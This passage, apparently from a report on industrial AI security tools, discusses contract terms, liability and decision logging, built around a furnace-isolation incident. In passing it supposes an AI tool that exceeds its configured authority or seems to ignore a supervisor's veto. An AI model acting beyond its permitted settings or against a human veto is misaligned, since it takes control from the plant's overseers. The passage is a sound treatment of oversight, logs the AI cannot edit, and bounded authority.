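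Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers of AI-enabled machinery to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised European ones appear. To avoid liability, manufacturers should also consider the state of science and technology. Researchers have documented false alarms, automation bias and the limits of human review for decades, and a manufacturer that overlooked all of this research could struggle to defend its design.

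If the request the supervisor approved didn't mention the heaters, her approval is at least as much evidence of a poor request as of a poor decision. If every approval transferred responsibility to her, a vendor could protect itself by adding an "approve" button without giving her any real control.

### Contract terms

In the 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that contracts require vendors to explain a product's AI features in detail. Vendors should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control when certain AI features are on, and should ask whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. For cloud services, the contract should set out who is responsible for AI security, incident response and audits.

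A plant that buys a tool with authority to act needs more specific terms:

- The contract lists the actions the tool may take, the conditions for each and who may change them.
- An update may not increase the tool's authority without the plant's written agreement.
- The security provider must phone a named role at the plant before it touches a running cell.
- The machine builder states what each controller does when each of its connections breaks.
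- Every party keeps its logs and hands over the relevant ones within a fixed time after an incident.
- The liability cap is high enough to cover the losses that the permitted actions can cause.

A vendor may refuse to pay for lost production because it can't control how its customers run their plants. The objection is fair if the plant can set the tool's authority freely. The parties could agree that the vendor pays when the tool exceeds its settings and the plant pays when the settings were unwise.

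The plant also has to check its existing contracts. Stouffer and colleagues note that a vendor's modem connection is sometimes part of its support agreement, so removing it may mean renegotiating the contract. A tool that ends remote sessions could cause the same problem. If the furnace vendor has promised to respond within 15 minutes, the agreement should state what happens to that promise when the plant's own tool locks the vendor out.

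### Logs that show who decided

After the furnace incident, the four parties will probably disagree about what happened. The plant's records should answer these questions:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What started the action? | The alarm, the data behind it and the version of the tool |
| Who or what gave the command? | An account that only the tool uses, or a personal account for each approver |
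| Did it have authority? | The tool's settings at that moment, and who last changed them |
| What did the approver know? | A copy of the request as it appeared on her screen, with the times she opened and answered it |
| What did the action do? | The firewall's own log and the furnace temperature before and after |

CISA and its partners likewise advise plants to record the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI a separate identity in the logs from people and ordinary machines. Shared logins, which Stouffer and colleagues note are common in OT, make these records less useful. If all furnace operators use one account, the log can show that an operator approved the isolation but not which one. A badge reader at the control room could help narrow down who it was.

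Unsynchronised clocks can make logs show events in the wrong order. Suppose the tool had a five-minute veto period that ended at 03:05:00. The HMI server's log shows the supervisor's veto at 03:04:30, so the tool appears to have ignored her. But if the server's clock was a minute slow, she pressed the button at 03:05:30, half a minute too late. Stouffer and colleagues recommend a common time source for all OT devices, and the plant should also record how far each clock deviates from it.

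Neither the AI security tool nor an intruder should be able to edit the plant's decision logs. CISA recommends sending logs of recorded privileged sessions out of the OT network to storage that has no control path back in, and the plant could do the same with its decision logs.

The plant also has to keep the logs long enough to cover later legal claims. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but under the product liability directive an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that its product was defective if it fails to. Six months of logs would therefore be too little for the vendor, or for a plant that wants to show what its supervisor saw during an incident.
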